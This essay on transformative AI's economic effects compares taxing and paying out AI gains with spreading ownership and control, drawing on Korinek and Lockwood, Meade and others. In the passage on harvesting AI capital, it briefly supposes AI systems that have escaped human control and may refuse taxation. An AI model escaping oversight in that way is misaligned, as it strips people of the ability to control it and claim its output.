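# Sharing the Wealth or Sharing the Decisions: Who Should Control and Who Should Gain from Advanced AI

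## Income, ownership and the right to decide

Economists, political theorists and people who work on AI policy disagree about who should receive the income that advanced artificial intelligence generates and who should decide how people build and use it. The prospect of *transformative AI* has made both questions pressing. The term means AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work, with effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It could make a society much richer while making most people's labor less valuable. One answer is to tax the gains and pay them out. Some argue that payments are not enough unless the people affected also share control over the decisions, since many of them may own nothing, and some live in other countries or will live after the government has made the payments.

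The transformation has not happened yet, but the technology is advancing quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that the computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months, and that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for urgent preparation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). A month later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers so far, although the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19% among young people.

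### Four things that usually travel together

*Income* is the wages, interest, dividends, rents and public payments a person receives over a year. *Wealth* is the value of what a person owns at a given moment, minus what the person owes. A young surgeon with student loans can have a high income and negative wealth. *Decision rights* are the recognized authority to choose how to use an asset, a firm, a technology or a public power. They do not always come with wealth, since a pension fund manager directs billions that belong to other people.

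Political power is the ability to shape the laws and public decisions that bind everyone, including the laws that determine who owns what. *Formal political power*, such as a vote, comes from law. *Actual political power* comes from what a group can do regardless of the law. Miners who can cut off a country's coal have it, and so does a crowd too large for the police to disperse.

In ordinary life, income, wealth, control and political influence go together. The owner of a bakery draws an income from it, counts it as wealth, decides what it bakes, and may have influence with the mayor. That is probably why debates about AI move so easily from "everyone should benefit" to "everyone should have a say", as if the first implied the second.

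Nonvoting shares separate a share in a company's returns from a say in its decisions. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has three classes of stock with the same economic return per share, but each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share ten, and each Class C share none. In the notice of its annual meeting, Alphabet (2026) therefore invited only holders of Class A and Class B to vote. One item was a proposal to set aside another 200 million Class C shares for the company's stock plan, and Class C shares carried no vote on this enlargement of their own class.

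Economists distinguish *cash-flow rights*, a claim on the income from an asset, from *control rights*, the authority to decide how to use it. A Class C holder has cash-flow rights but almost no control rights. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the stock, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. (PRI is a network of investors that promotes responsible investment.) A dissatisfied Class C holder can sell, but the buyer gets no vote either, and Page and Brin still choose the directors.

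### Gains and control, broad and narrow

Since gains and control can separate, an arrangement can spread either of them, both or neither. Each combination already exists somewhere.

| | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad gains** | Macau's Wealth Partaking Scheme. Residents receive a yearly cash payment; a committee of 400 people elects the head of the government that pays it. | Norway's oil fund. Its returns help to finance the national budget; an elected parliament sets its rules. |
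| **Narrow gains** | xAI as a private company in 2025. The founder, employees with stock and large investors stood to gain; the founder ran it. | Arizona's utility commission. Voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices; the profits of the private power companies go to shareholders. |

Examples fit these cells to different degrees. Arizona's voters have some say over a power company's prices but not over most of what it does. A listed company like Alphabet fits only partly in the upper left, because anyone with some savings can buy a share but a large part of the population owns no stock. "Broad" always means broad within some group. Norway's fund holds shares in companies all over the world, but the people who work for those companies or live near their plants neither elect the Norwegian parliament nor draw on the Norwegian budget.

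People could have equal incomes without having equal control over the economy. Growiec and his co-authors consider two extreme policies for an economy in which machines do all the work. In one, everybody owns an equal share of all capital. In the other, a small group keeps ownership, but the state taxes away the entire return and divides it equally among everyone. Both policies produce the same distribution of income in their model. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, describes a third way to reach the same incomes, in which the state owns all capital and lets AI entrepreneurs compete in using it. Citizens would receive cash, decide what to buy and take part in politics, but would make no decisions about production.

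### Why AI makes the question urgent

Most people's main economic asset today is their capacity to work, which is naturally distributed fairly evenly. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, and has to do cognitive work in person. Skills and schooling differ, but within limits. Owners of capital, by contrast, can accumulate it indefinitely and leave it to their heirs. The Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality at the City University of New York, describes income from capital as much more concentrated than income from labor across rich capitalist economies.

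How much this matters for incomes depends on capital's share of national income. Trammell and Patel note that two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, which adds next to nothing to inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Capital's share is larger, but in developed countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40%. The rest, the *labor share*, is paid for work and reaches far more people.

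On the standard view, which the two writers follow, labor's share of income has stayed up because machines need people to operate them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise. Better AI need not lower that share. If some important goods still required human work, demand for it could become intense and labor's share could even rise. But once labor is no longer a bottleneck anywhere, robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%.

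Growiec and colleagues put the same point in a formula. Let *s* stand for the share of income earned by each input, and *V* for how unequally people hold that input (the variance of its logarithm). With *K* for physical capital, *H* for human cognitive work and *A* for AI software, overall inequality in what people own and can do is

*V* = *s*ₖ²*V*ₖ + *s*ₕ²*V*ₕ + *s*ₐ²*V*ₐ + terms for the overlap between holdings.

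Today *s*ₕ is large and *V*ₕ is small, which holds the total down. Under full automation *s*ₕ goes to zero. More surprisingly, *s*ₐ does too, because the software can spread to all the available hardware, leaving the hardware (computing power and robots) as the scarce input. Only *s*ₖ²*V*ₖ is left, with *s*ₖ equal to one, so inequality ends up as great as the inequality in holdings of physical capital, even if those holdings become no more concentrated. This result assumes that AI can replace people in *all* essential tasks. In the same model, if some tasks can still be done only by people, labor keeps a substantial share of income in the long run.

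### How concentrated ownership is

The usual measure of inequality is the *Gini coefficient*. It is based on a curve that shows, for each fraction of the population counted from the poorest up, the fraction of the total that those people hold. If everyone holds the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more the richest hold, the further the curve sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything.

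The Gini coefficient for American stock ownership can be calculated from Trammell and Patel's list of public stock holdings by group for 2023. The poorer half of households own 1% of the stock, the next 40% own 6%, the next 9% own 39%, and the richest 1% own 54%. The Lorenz curve is therefore at 1% after the poorest half of households, 7% after the poorest 90%, and 46% after the poorest 99%. The area under it is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 under the diagonal. Dividing the difference, 0.45, by 0.5 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.9.

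Growiec and colleagues take three US figures from that essay: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for public stock. All three are open to dispute. The stock figure is inferred from the group shares above by treating everyone within a group as equal. Holdings within the top 1% are surely unequal too, so the true figure is probably higher. Trammell first gave 0.83 for wealth and lowered it after the bank UBS withdrew the report behind it. For income, Gresser (2024), in *Trade Fact of the Week*, lists 0.485 for 2023. But the argument depends only on the order of the three figures, which none of these corrections changes.

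If all Americans held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100% would raise the income Gini from 0.42 to around 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But the mix differs in a way that hurts people with little wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no stock in 2022. Among the poorer half of Americans, housing makes up about half of all wealth, and an inexpensive house contributes nothing to running robots or data centers. Young AI firms also often stay private while they grow fastest, which keeps small savers out. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They use a Gini of 0.95 to illustrate where incomes might settle even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and they expect more inequality if the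 rich continue to save at higher rates and earn higher returns.

These figures about money also bear on control. Ordinary shares come with votes, so whoever owns most of the stock elects most of the directors. The two writers add in passing that concentrated capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power.

Automation also affects the actual power of people who own nothing. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. The essay credits Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson with a well-known account of how democracy spread, in which industrialization gave a mass of workers economic power and a means of organizing, and the vote followed. If that account is right, workers whom nobody needs might keep their formal power for a while but lose the economic power that supported it. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this, partly because the ability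 to do damage is also a kind of power and may stay widespread.

### Two items on the research agenda

Economists who study the subject already treat income and control as separate questions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economics, including income distribution and, separately, decision-making power. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that makes productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as it has historically.

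In the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, the three economists' questions about income differ in kind from those about decision-making. On income, the economists ask whether AI will displace most workers or raise demand for some of them, who will receive the gains, and how far policy can change the outcome. On decision-making, they ask whether one AI system, a handful or many will prevail, and whether large retailers and manufacturers will pull further ahead of small ones. The decision-making questions are mostly about market structure and leave out who has a say within a firm or over it. A market with fifty competing AI companies could still give employees, users and neighbors no vote in any of them.

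In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek discuss a model in which AI makes central planning efficient. If AI does this, they write, "who controls AI systems becomes the central question of political economy".

### Four positions

Supporters of *redistribution* would let markets allocate income from AI and then tax it to fund transfers, such as a universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Supporters of *predistribution* would spread capital, skills and access beforehand, so that people receive their income as owners. They would do this mainly through universal basic capital, a share of income-earning assets held by or for every person. Those who prioritize *shared control* argue that people need a part in the decisions, because whoever decides alone can later cut the payments or take back the assets.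 Defenders of the *all-affected principle* hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, including people who own no part of the technology and are not owed a transfer by any government that taxes it.

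## The case for redistributing income

Supporters of redistribution argue that everyone else could be better off even if private owners kept making the decisions about AI. If AI makes an economy many times richer, taxing away a small share of the owners' gains would cover everyone else's losses, and taxing away a larger share could make everyone rich. Owners would still have an incentive to invest, and governments would not have to learn how to run AI companies.

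### What compensation would cost

Almost every economic reform hurts someone. In 1846 Britain abolished the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. People who bought bread gained but landowners lost, so the reform was not a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a weaker standard. Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never pay them. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes Kaldor as saying that whether the landowners should receive anything was "a political question".

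Suppose an economy consists of 99 workers who earn 50 each and one owner who earns 500, for a total of 5,450. AI then multiplies output by ten, to 54,500. Each worker's income falls to 25 because machines now do much of their work, and the owner receives the other 52,025. Restoring every worker's income to 50 would take 2,475, which is under 5% of the owner's income.

| | Each worker | Owner | Tax on the owner's new income |
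|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 500 | – |
| After AI, no transfer | 25 | 52,025 | 0% |
| Workers back to their old income | 50 | 49,550 | 4.8% |
| Everyone ten times richer than before | 500 | 5,000 | 90.4% |
| Equal incomes | 545 | 545 | 99.0% |

Compensating workers for their losses is cheap, and the owner still ends up 99 times richer than before. But giving workers a proportional share of the growth takes 90% of the owner's income. People who say that AI could easily "compensate everyone" may mean either.

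Nothing in the example shows that the owner compensates the workers. In the second row of the table, the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even though each worker has lost half of a modest income. Hicks (1939) observed in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that reformers had mostly pushed their measures through without compensating anyone, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the stricter standard, held in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if someone carries it out.

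Hicks also warned that almost any method of compensation affects production, and that economists should subtract the loss. In the 100-person economy, the owner could still compensate the workers after large losses. If half the money were lost to evasion, administration and lower investment, restoring the workers' incomes would cost 9.5% of the owner's income instead of 4.8%. If nine-tenths were lost, it would cost just under half. But the owner can absorb these losses because output grew tenfold. Suppose AI raised output by only 10%, to 5,995, and each worker's income still fell to 25. The owner would receive 3,520, and restoring the workers' incomes would take 70% of it even if no money were lost. If half were lost, the owner could not afford to restore them.

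The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941. When a change produces more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. For example, AI might make entertainment abundant while data centers use up land and electricity. The winners might be able to compensate the losers for the change, and the losers might also be able to compensate the winners for reversing it. The problem does not arise in an economy with only one good, such as the 100-person economy.

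### Why a theorist might leave production alone

Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, but most supporters of redistribution do make such comparisons. They rely on *diminishing marginal utility*, the idea that an extra unit of income does less for a person who already has a lot. A common measure of well-being is the logarithm of income, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On this measure, an extra unit is worth about 2,000 times as much to a worker with 25 as to an owner with 52,025.

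On this measure, the 99 workers lose a total of 68.6 units of well-being when their incomes halve, and the owner gains 4.6. Total well-being therefore falls even though the economy produces ten times as much. Paying the compensation removes the workers' loss and reduces the owner's well-being by only 0.05 units. This is a stronger argument for transfers than the Kaldor-Hicks test provides, because it gives a reason to make the payment.

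The *second welfare theorem* provides a reason to redistribute without interfering in production. It applies under ideal conditions, including perfect competition and no side effects on people outside a transaction. A competitive market can then reach any efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the government first makes the right *lump-sum transfers*. These are payments or taxes whose size a person cannot change by working less, saving less or moving money around, so they give nobody a reason to behave differently.

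*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) applies this to the choice of technology. In its model, a planner who can make lump-sum transfers first picks the technology that produces the most, then moves income between people until an extra unit does as much good for one person as for any other. If everyone's well-being counts equally and depends on income in the same way, each person in the 100-person economy ends up with 545. The planner can therefore ignore the distribution of income when choosing the technology. If the real world worked like this, owners could choose the technology and a government could choose the distribution, and neither would need to interfere with the other.

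The theorem does not determine which distribution to choose. The economics blog interfluidity (2014) compares economists' usual response to the old joke about the economist on a desert island who assumes a can opener. Economists assume that "there exist political institutions that adjudicate distributional tradeoffs", and advise on how to carry out whatever those institutions decide.

### What a government could tax

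Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing work, and AI would shrink the income people earn from it. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments could tax instead, and divide the future into two stages. In stage 1, labor loses its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption.

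Let α be capital's share of output, which leaves 1 − α for workers. A tax on labor cannot collect more than workers earn. It will collect less, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. If ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε = 0.5, a 10% rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 5% more. With capital's share at a third, roughly today's level, the formula then gives 50% of output. With capital's share at 90%, it gives 9.5%, and the government would need a tax rate of 95% to collect even that. At 99%, it gives 1%. By comparison, all American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood note that wages could still rise in absolute terms if output grew enough. But taxes on wages would reach hardly any of the income that had made society richer.

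In stage 1 they would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Owners pay a consumption tax whenever they buy something for themselves, whatever the source of their money. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. For instance, a 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and a 20% levy on existing wealth. Once wages have disappeared, only the levy on wealth remains.

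A consumption tax also discourages investment less than a tax on profits or interest does. Suppose someone has 100 and could double it by investing for ten years. With a 25% consumption tax, they can consume 80 now or 160 later, so waiting still doubles their consumption. With a 50% tax on the investment return, they can consume 100 now or 150 later, so waiting is less attractive and people invest less. In the extreme case of an economy without labor, Korinek and Lockwood find that raising the consumption tax ever higher and paying out the revenue equally would bring everyone close to equal consumption without discouraging any investment.

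In practice, no government could tax consumption at extreme rates, because people would evade the tax or make things at home that they would otherwise buy. If these problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on ordinary returns to capital, since a small one does more good through redistribution than harm through lost investment. Governments would not need extreme rates to meet ordinary needs, though. By Korinek and Lockwood's rough calculation, a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace every current American tax.

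They apply the same reasoning to the popular proposals for taxing AI. In stage 1, they would tax AI services that people buy for their own use, such as a chatbot subscription or a house-cleaning robot, but mostly spare the computing power and robots that businesses use in production.

### Rents

A government can tax some capital income without discouraging investment. This income is called *economic rent*, the return above the minimum needed to bring the investment about. If a company would have built a data center for a return of 8% but earns 30%, the government can take most of the extra 22 points and the data center is still worth building. Land is the classic source of rent, since nobody has to be paid to create it. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, some unique datasets, and the profits of companies that face little competition. They think AI may generate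 large rents of this last kind.

Rents are hard to recognize. Suppose ten companies each invest 100 in a risky AI project. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back 1,200. Together they earned only 20%, although the winner's profit looks like an enormous rent. If they had expected the government to take most of that profit, none of them would have invested. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this problem and suggest taxing profits above specified thresholds as a practical approach, but whoever sets the thresholds still has to guess how much of a large profit was a reward for risk.

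### Harvesting AI capital

Consumption taxes raise too little if little of the output goes to human consumption. The owner in the 100-person economy might spend 1,000 on personal purchases and the rest on more data centers. A 37.5% tax on those personal purchases would raise 375, far short of the 2,475 the workers need.

Korinek and Lockwood treat stage 2 as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much wood to cut from a growing forest. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, spends part of its resources on its own goals, and reinvests the rest. The government taxes a share τ of the capital every year, and people live entirely on the revenue. A higher τ lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow.

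Let β be the weight that people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's, and let well-being be the logarithm of consumption. Leaving out everything that the tax rate cannot change, people's lifetime well-being is

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

A higher tax raises the first term, because people receive a larger share each year, but lowers the second, because the stock grows more slowly. The sum is highest when τ = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, the best tax is 4%, roughly the rate at which people discount the future. The best tax does not depend on how productive the AI is or what goals it pursues. A nonprofit that ran an AI system for humanity's benefit would follow the same rule, releasing 4% of its resources for consumption each year and reinvesting the rest.

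The 4% tax is higher than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital, not just to the year's profit. If a stock of 100 grows to 120, the tax takes 4.8, about a quarter of the growth. The figure also depends on using the logarithm. If people are less willing to delay consumption in order to consume more later, and the stock grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11%. The 4% is better understood as the result of a simple case than as a recommendation.

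Both rates assume a government that can collect the tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them. If people are still in charge, Weinzierl worries less than Korinek and Lockwood do about the damage from taxing capital, because lost investment would matter little amid such abundance and most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and profits. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because these taxes make the economic system more legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out. On this view, redistribution moves money to people who need it and also helps justify leaving the rest of the wealth, and the control that comes with it, in private hands.

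### Paying the money out

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government distributes its revenue equally to everyone as a universal basic income. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, considers a modest version for the United States. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP. Nayebi estimates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund the payments, under the pessimistic assumption that it creates no new jobs.

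The answer depends heavily on the public's share of those profits, whether it comes from taxes or ownership. AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation if the share is 15%, Nayebi's figure for the present, but only three times as productive if it is 33%. Funding a payment of 11% of GDP from a 15% share requires capital income of 73% of GDP after operating costs, far above the level in any modern economy. With a 33% share, the required capital income falls to a third of GDP.

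Nayebi also finds that the payment is easier to fund under a monopoly, or in a market with a few large firms, because such firms earn larger profits for the government to tax. Competition shrinks these profits and raises the threshold. This is awkward for anyone who also cares about control, because a basic income is easiest to fund when very few firms make the decisions. The recipients would also fund part of the payment themselves through the monopolist's higher prices.

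A fixed payment would restore lost income but would not give people a share of later growth. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor a basic income that rises with capital income and draws on taxes on capital. Korinek suggests a similar "Seed Universal Income" in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). It would grow automatically with income from sources other than work. In the 100-person economy, a fixed payment of 25 would leave workers at 50 forever, while an indexed payment could start at 25 and grow with the owner's income.

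AI companies could also adopt a *windfall clause*, a voluntary commitment to share exceptional returns, for example by giving away part of any profit above a very high threshold. Such a promise costs a company little while the profits remain unlikely, so it may be easier to obtain before anyone knows which company will succeed. Korinek and Lockwood regard windfall clauses as a kind of insurance, along with sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital. The companies owe little if AI disappoints, but if it transforms the economy, the money arrives just as revenue from taxes on wages collapses. However, the clauses bind only the companies that sign them, and every kind of redistribution depends on whether very powerful owners would keep paying.

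### The objection about displaced workers

Weinzierl expects the shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption to be fairly easy. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and the American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. Weinzierl thinks it will be harder to deal with what happens to people who lose their work. Not working could become the norm after transformative AI, and Weinzierl suspects that a large, permanent basic income would be only a limited help to societies in that change.

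Weinzierl's alternative is to use the tax revenue to subsidize work. Economists call such a subsidy a negative tax rate, because the government pays people for earning instead of taxing them. People might be paid for each hour they spend on an activity that earns little today but means a lot to them. Public investment could also create new kinds of jobs, for example in space development.

Korinek and Lockwood take a different view of when this would be worthwhile. Citing earlier work by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, they hold that a government should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. It might create social ties and political stability that benefit others, or give the day a structure that people don't appreciate until they lose it. Otherwise, they argue, people are better off receiving the money and choosing for themselves. The dispute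 is therefore about the size of these neglected benefits, which neither side estimates. Weinzierl presents the doubt about basic income as an intuition, and concedes that it may be impossible to know the full effects of a large basic income until somebody tries one.

### Lump sums, borders and the measure of well-being

The argument so far has assumed that governments can make lump-sum transfers. To do so properly, a government would have to tax people on their talents and luck, which it cannot observe. If it taxes their incomes instead, it gives them a reason to earn less.

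Transformative AI would remove part of this problem. If nobody earned anything from work, differences in earning ability would no longer matter for taxes, and an equal payment to everyone would be a lump-sum transfer to its recipients, as the second welfare theorem requires. Financing the payment would still be a problem. A one-time levy on existing wealth has no effect on investment only if owners did not expect it and do not fear another. A government that has raised money this way once will be tempted to do it again, and owners who foresee this will invest less. Korinek and Lockwood set such levies aside for this reason, and because owners could object that the levies amount to expropriation.

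Owners can also take their capital elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood's model has only one country, so nobody in it can escape a tax by moving. Suppose the owner in the 100-person economy could move to a country without taxes at a cost of 3% of income. Any tax above 3% would then make moving worthwhile, so the government could collect at most 1,561, which would bring each worker up to about 41 instead of 50. If the owner did leave, the workers would receive nothing. Even a tax that is small compared with the owner's gains can be too high if other governments charge less.

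This threat affects some taxes more than others. Land can't be moved, and a finished data center is expensive to move, but a company can build its next data center in another country and easily shift software and paper profits there. A consumption tax depends on where the buyer spends, so a company can't avoid it by moving its servers, though a rich owner can still move and shop abroad. The stage 2 tax on AI capital is probably the most exposed, because when capital grows quickly, most of that growth can soon shift to other countries. Governments could agree on a minimum rate, but each would gain by undercutting the others.

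Some countries may never have owned the capital. Growiec and colleagues allow for the possibility that foreigners own a country's machines and AI, so the income goes abroad. They note that whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the gains makes no difference to inequality within a country behind the technological frontier. The government of such a country may want to redistribute income but have very little available.

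Korinek and Lockwood also assume that well-being depends only on consumption and, while people still work, the burden of working. By that measure, someone who loses a job but receives the same income without working is better off, whether or not they liked the job or had any part in the decision to abolish it. The conclusion that owners can keep all the decisions without harming anyone else depends partly on this measure. If people value having a say for its own sake, the cost of compensation in the 100-person economy doesn't account for their losing it.

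### Choosing the direction of technology

In Korinek and Stiglitz's ideal case, the planner could pick the most productive technology because transfers would then provide for everyone. The main part of their analysis removes the transfers, so the planner can help poorer people only by choosing technologies that raise the price of what those people have to sell, which is usually their labor. The best technology is then generally not the most productive one.

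One of their models concerns how many tasks to automate. Machines do a fraction of the tasks and people do the rest, and the machines' owners receive the same fraction of total income. Suppose there is one unit of capital and one of labor. Output is highest, at 2, when machines do half the tasks. A free market produces this split, and workers receive 1. If machines did only 40% of the tasks, output would fall by 2%, to 1.96, but workers would receive 60% of it, or about 1.18, which is 18% more than before.

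If transfers were costless, it would be better to automate half the tasks and tax the owners. But if more than about 18% of the money were lost in the transfer, automating less would give workers the same income at a lower cost to the owners. In the later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude more generally that steering technology is worth more when the social safety net is less efficient. The direction of innovation then matters in itself, and somebody has to decide it by considering more than output.

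Firms left to themselves may not choose the most productive technology. In the 2020 draft, specialized workers produce more but can also bargain for higher pay. A firm that maximizes profit may therefore prefer a less productive method that makes its workers easier to replace. Taxing the firm's profits does not recover the lost output.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest several groups that could do the steering. Inventors who want to benefit society could consider the effects on wages. Governments could do the same when they fund research, and could stop taxing labor more heavily than machines. Unions and works councils, which represent employees within a company, could influence its investments where they have a right to take part in the decision. These options differ in who decides. If taxes change, some technologies become more profitable but the owners still choose among them, while a works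 council with real authority shares in the choice.

Even well-meaning people may find it hard to tell which technologies help workers. Ride-hailing apps make each driver more productive by reducing the time spent looking for passengers. But if demand for rides does not grow enough, fewer hours of driving are needed and pay falls. Korinek and Stiglitz think this seems to have happened.

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, argues against steering mainly because policymakers would struggle to predict whether a technology will replace workers or assist them, how it will affect hiring in other industries, and which later inventions it will make possible. AT&T's mechanical telephone switches put many American women out of work from the 1930s on, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But younger women found work in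 other fields, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. EIG also fears that the largest AI companies, which understand the technology better than their regulators, would shape the rules to keep out competitors. It would rather help workers who lose their jobs than steer the technology.

The example of the telephone operators partly supports both sides. Innovation brought large benefits that no planner would have foreseen, but much of the harm fell on the women who lost their jobs. One compromise is to steer technology only until the generation of workers it would harm has retired. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020) find that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are in the labor force, and that the best robot tax is zero once they have retired.

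Korinek and Stiglitz also expect the case for protecting jobs to weaken eventually. In the 2026 version, the benefits of steering increase at first as technology devalues labor. Beyond a critical point they decline, because there is little wage income left to protect, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Steering would continue, but it would aim increasingly at people's well-being instead of their productivity as workers. Korinek and Lockwood likewise see a lasting role for steering innovation towards making what people consume cheaper. Somebody would still have to choose whether to make, say, medicine or entertainment cheaper, and a tax on profits leaves that choice with the owners.

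## The case for spreading ownership of capital in advance

Supporters of predistribution want more people to own capital while most people still have wages and political influence. Korinek and Lockwood also count steering technological development as a kind of predistribution, because it changes what people earn from work rather than who owns the machines.

### Acting early

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (August 2025), Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue for spreading ownership of capital before labor markets collapse. They think it plausible that no government will find the political will for very large transfers until that happens. By then, a few people may own the capital that produces most income and may be powerful enough to escape serious taxation. Everyone else will have lost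 the means to insist on it, because businesses that need few workers have less reason to compromise with them, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to answer to them. People would then depend on a basic income that they had little power to protect.

Huang and Manning would therefore spread assets and skills first. They cite as one precedent the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. For AI they suggest training, cheap computing power, and public funds that own shares. Companies might also trade shares for concessions. For example, a trucking company could give its drivers shares in exchange for permission to replace them with driverless trucks. Even a basic income would count as predistribution if it started early enough for people to invest it.

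Training helps people only as long as somebody pays for human work, while shares in the machines would still bring in income after paid work ended.

Shares are also cheaper before the boom. In the 100-person economy, where AI raises the owner's income from 500 to 52,025, a 4.8% stake in the owner's capital would make up the workers' loss. Suppose capital sells for ten times its current annual income and the owner doesn't need to raise new money. Before anyone expects the boom, the stake costs 238, or about 2.40 per worker, which is 5% of a year's pay. After AI succeeds, the same stake costs 24,750, or about 250 per worker, which is five years of their old pay.

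Shares are cheap before a boom only if investors do not expect it. AI share prices already reflect a good deal of optimism, so a fund that buys at market prices will earn unusual returns only if AI does even better than investors expect. The purchase works mainly as insurance. To give people more than insurance, a government has to obtain the shares below their market price or pay for them with taxes on the rich.

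The argument from timing also has a gap, because owners who could defeat a tax might be able to dilute small shareholders or persuade a government to sell its fund. Huang and Manning's argument therefore depends on ownership being harder to undo than a payment. Ownership may be harder to undo, since a legislature can cut a payment in its next budget, while seizing shares from millions of people would threaten the property law that protects large owners too. Shares that the state holds on the people's behalf have less of this protection.

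### Meade and Rawls on property

The British economist James Meade, who had advised the Labour government of 1945–50 according to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*, was worried about automation in 1964. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, published that year, he reported that the richest 5% of people in the United Kingdom owned 75% of personal wealth, and asked what would happen if machines reduced workers' share of income.

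Let *q* be the share of all personal income that comes from work. Let *p* be the top 5%'s share of income from property and *l* their share of earnings. Their share of total income is then

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*.

Meade estimated that in 1959 the top 5% received 66% of income from property and 17% of income from work. If work provides 85% of all income, the top 5% receive 24% of the total. Their share rises to 29% if work provides 75%, and to 66% under full automation, when work provides none. Meade described "a hideous outlook" in which there were a few enormously rich owners and a mass of poor people, many of them working as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

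A welfare state could prevent this by taxing the rich and paying the poor. Meade thought the necessary tax rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and that the payments would leave property as unequal as before. Even with fairly equal incomes, he wrote, unequal property brings "an unequal distribution of power and status". People with property can live on it for a while, so they can risk defying an employer or a public official, while people without it have to keep earning or qualifying for benefits.

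Meade's alternative combined a *property-owning democracy*, in which every citizen would own a moderate amount of capital, with more state ownership of property. His main instrument was a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the total the recipient had received over a lifetime. The rich could reduce the tax by leaving their money to people who had inherited little. His program also included measures to lower the relative fertility of people with low earning capacity, which Huang and Manning do not propose.

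Equal holdings would not stay equal by themselves. In Meade's account, a person's property grows each year at the rate

*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*) / *K*,

where *K* is the property, *V* the return on it, *E* the person's earnings and *S* the fraction of income saved. Suppose two people each earn 5, save 10% of their income and get a 5% return. One has property of 10, which grows by 5.5%, and the other has 1,000, which grows by 0.55%. Earnings help the smaller property catch up. If AI eliminates earnings, *k* is simply *S* times *V*, and both properties grow by 0.5%. But Meade found that large properties earn higher returns, and assumed that people with higher incomes save more of them. If the richer person saves 20% and gets 7%, the larger property grows by 1.4% and the gap widens every year. A government that handed out capital once would therefore have to keep correcting the distribution.

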